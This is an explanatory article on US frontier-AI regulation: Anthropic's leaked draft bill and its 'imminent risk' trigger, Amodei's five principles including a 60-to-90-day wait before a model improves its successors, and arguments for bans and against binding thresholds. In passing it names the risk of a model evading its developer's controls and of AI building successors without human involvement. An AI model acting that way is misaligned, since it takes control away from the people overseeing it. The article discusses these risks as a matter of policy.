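Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law since at least October, when Politico obtained a copy. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

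The figures match those in California's law, but the draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model. California uses them mainly to decide what developers must assess and report. The word "imminent" makes the draft's trigger much harder to meet. If officials know of nobody planning an attack with Astra, a judge might well find that the risk is foreseeable but not imminent. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest capability level and the draft would still give the government no power to stop it.

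Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce Department officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to block a model, and that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period would start when they finished their assessment, not when the danger appeared. The draft would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

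Anthropic said its draft AI safety bill would let the government block or deter dangerous releases of the most powerful models. Safety advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes well beyond that draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

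- Risk assessment: developers would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: a government agency or licensed third party would do this. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
- Embedded evaluators: independent experts would have access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how safeguards work in practice.
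- A waiting period: developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safeguards matched to ability: the authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the corresponding safety and security standards.

The power to block a model after testing depends on estimated risk, while the power in the last principle depends on capability. An authority using the last principle would therefore have to show only that a model had reached a capability level and lacked the required protections, not that an attack was likely.

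Amodei calls this an "early outline". Legislators would still have to decide which capability levels count, what protections each one requires, and what makes a new model "much more capable" than the last. Developers have struggled with the same questions in their own frameworks.

The waiting period is easier to specify, but it might slow progress less than it seems to. With a 60-day wait, a company could still go through up to six generations a year if it built each one very quickly. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, argues that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei's narrower aim is to prevent AI from building its successors with no human involvement, and to give people time to study each model first.

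### Who should write the thresholds?

The companies that know the most about frontier models would also have to obey the rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* raised this problem with Anthropic's draft. Anthropic had a direct interest in limiting the government's powers because Washington had forced it to suspend two models for nearly three weeks in June.

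Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has commented on both of Anthropic's proposals. In October he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. He was much harsher after Amodei's essay. He agreed with many of the five principles but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was not designed to achieve them, and he predicted that the company would go on opposing strong laws. To test this, he proposed writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

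Amodei's position on state law also differs from the draft's. In the passages thezvi quotes, he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Companies can still supply evidence without making the final decision. OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, are useful to a regulator even if OpenAI doesn't choose the limit. Letting developers pay their evaluators is riskier. Anthropic's draft allows it if the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Anthropic's earlier policy framework addressed this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's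 *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### How quickly would a legal threshold age?

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He advised policymakers to encourage companies to keep revising their safety practices, rather than impose detailed rules or wait for the field to mature. Pachocki makes the related point that the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4.

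A law can avoid naming a test and let an agency update the details. OpenAI wants limits that evolve, and Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period. But if officials can easily update a threshold, companies can lobby them to loosen it, especially when a profitable model is about to cross it. Anthropic dropped its own promise to hold models back after less than two and a half years because of competition. Requiring an agency to publish its reasons before it relaxes a threshold would make such lobbying harder, but it would also keep some outdated rules in place for longer.

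### A ban instead

Some legislators think such thresholds would allow too much. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and add criminal penalties.

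They argue that slowing down doesn't help if it still leads to a system nobody can control. Westover and Sheffield add that government approval could make matters worse by giving companies legitimacy for work that remains dangerous. Amodei replies that authoritarian states might build such AI first, that the benefits are great and that it can be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain the claim about safety. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined, because the argument about authoritarian states would not apply then.

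A ban would still need a threshold. Current models outperform most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so officials would have to decide which abilities count and how to test for them, preferably before a developer finishes building a prohibited system. Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that the temporary pause would allow time to work this out.

### The case against binding thresholds

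President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". He argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On this view, if a threshold binds only American companies, a dangerous model could still be built, and China would be more likely to build it.

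Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects to the regulator itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out new competitors.

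Anthropic's October draft would have limited officials' power by requiring them to persuade a judge, but safety advocates attacked it for making dangerous models too hard to stop. Congress can't fully address both concerns, because a regulator that must prove an imminent catastrophe in court will rarely abuse its power but may act too late.

To address competition from China, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres and better protection against theft. He thinks this would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be careful. He estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait would probably delay progress by less than 90 days, since other research could continue in the meantime. But a full 90-day delay could use up between a quarter and a half of that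 lead, and the wait would apply again to each major new model. His plan therefore depends heavily on export controls slowing Chinese developers too.
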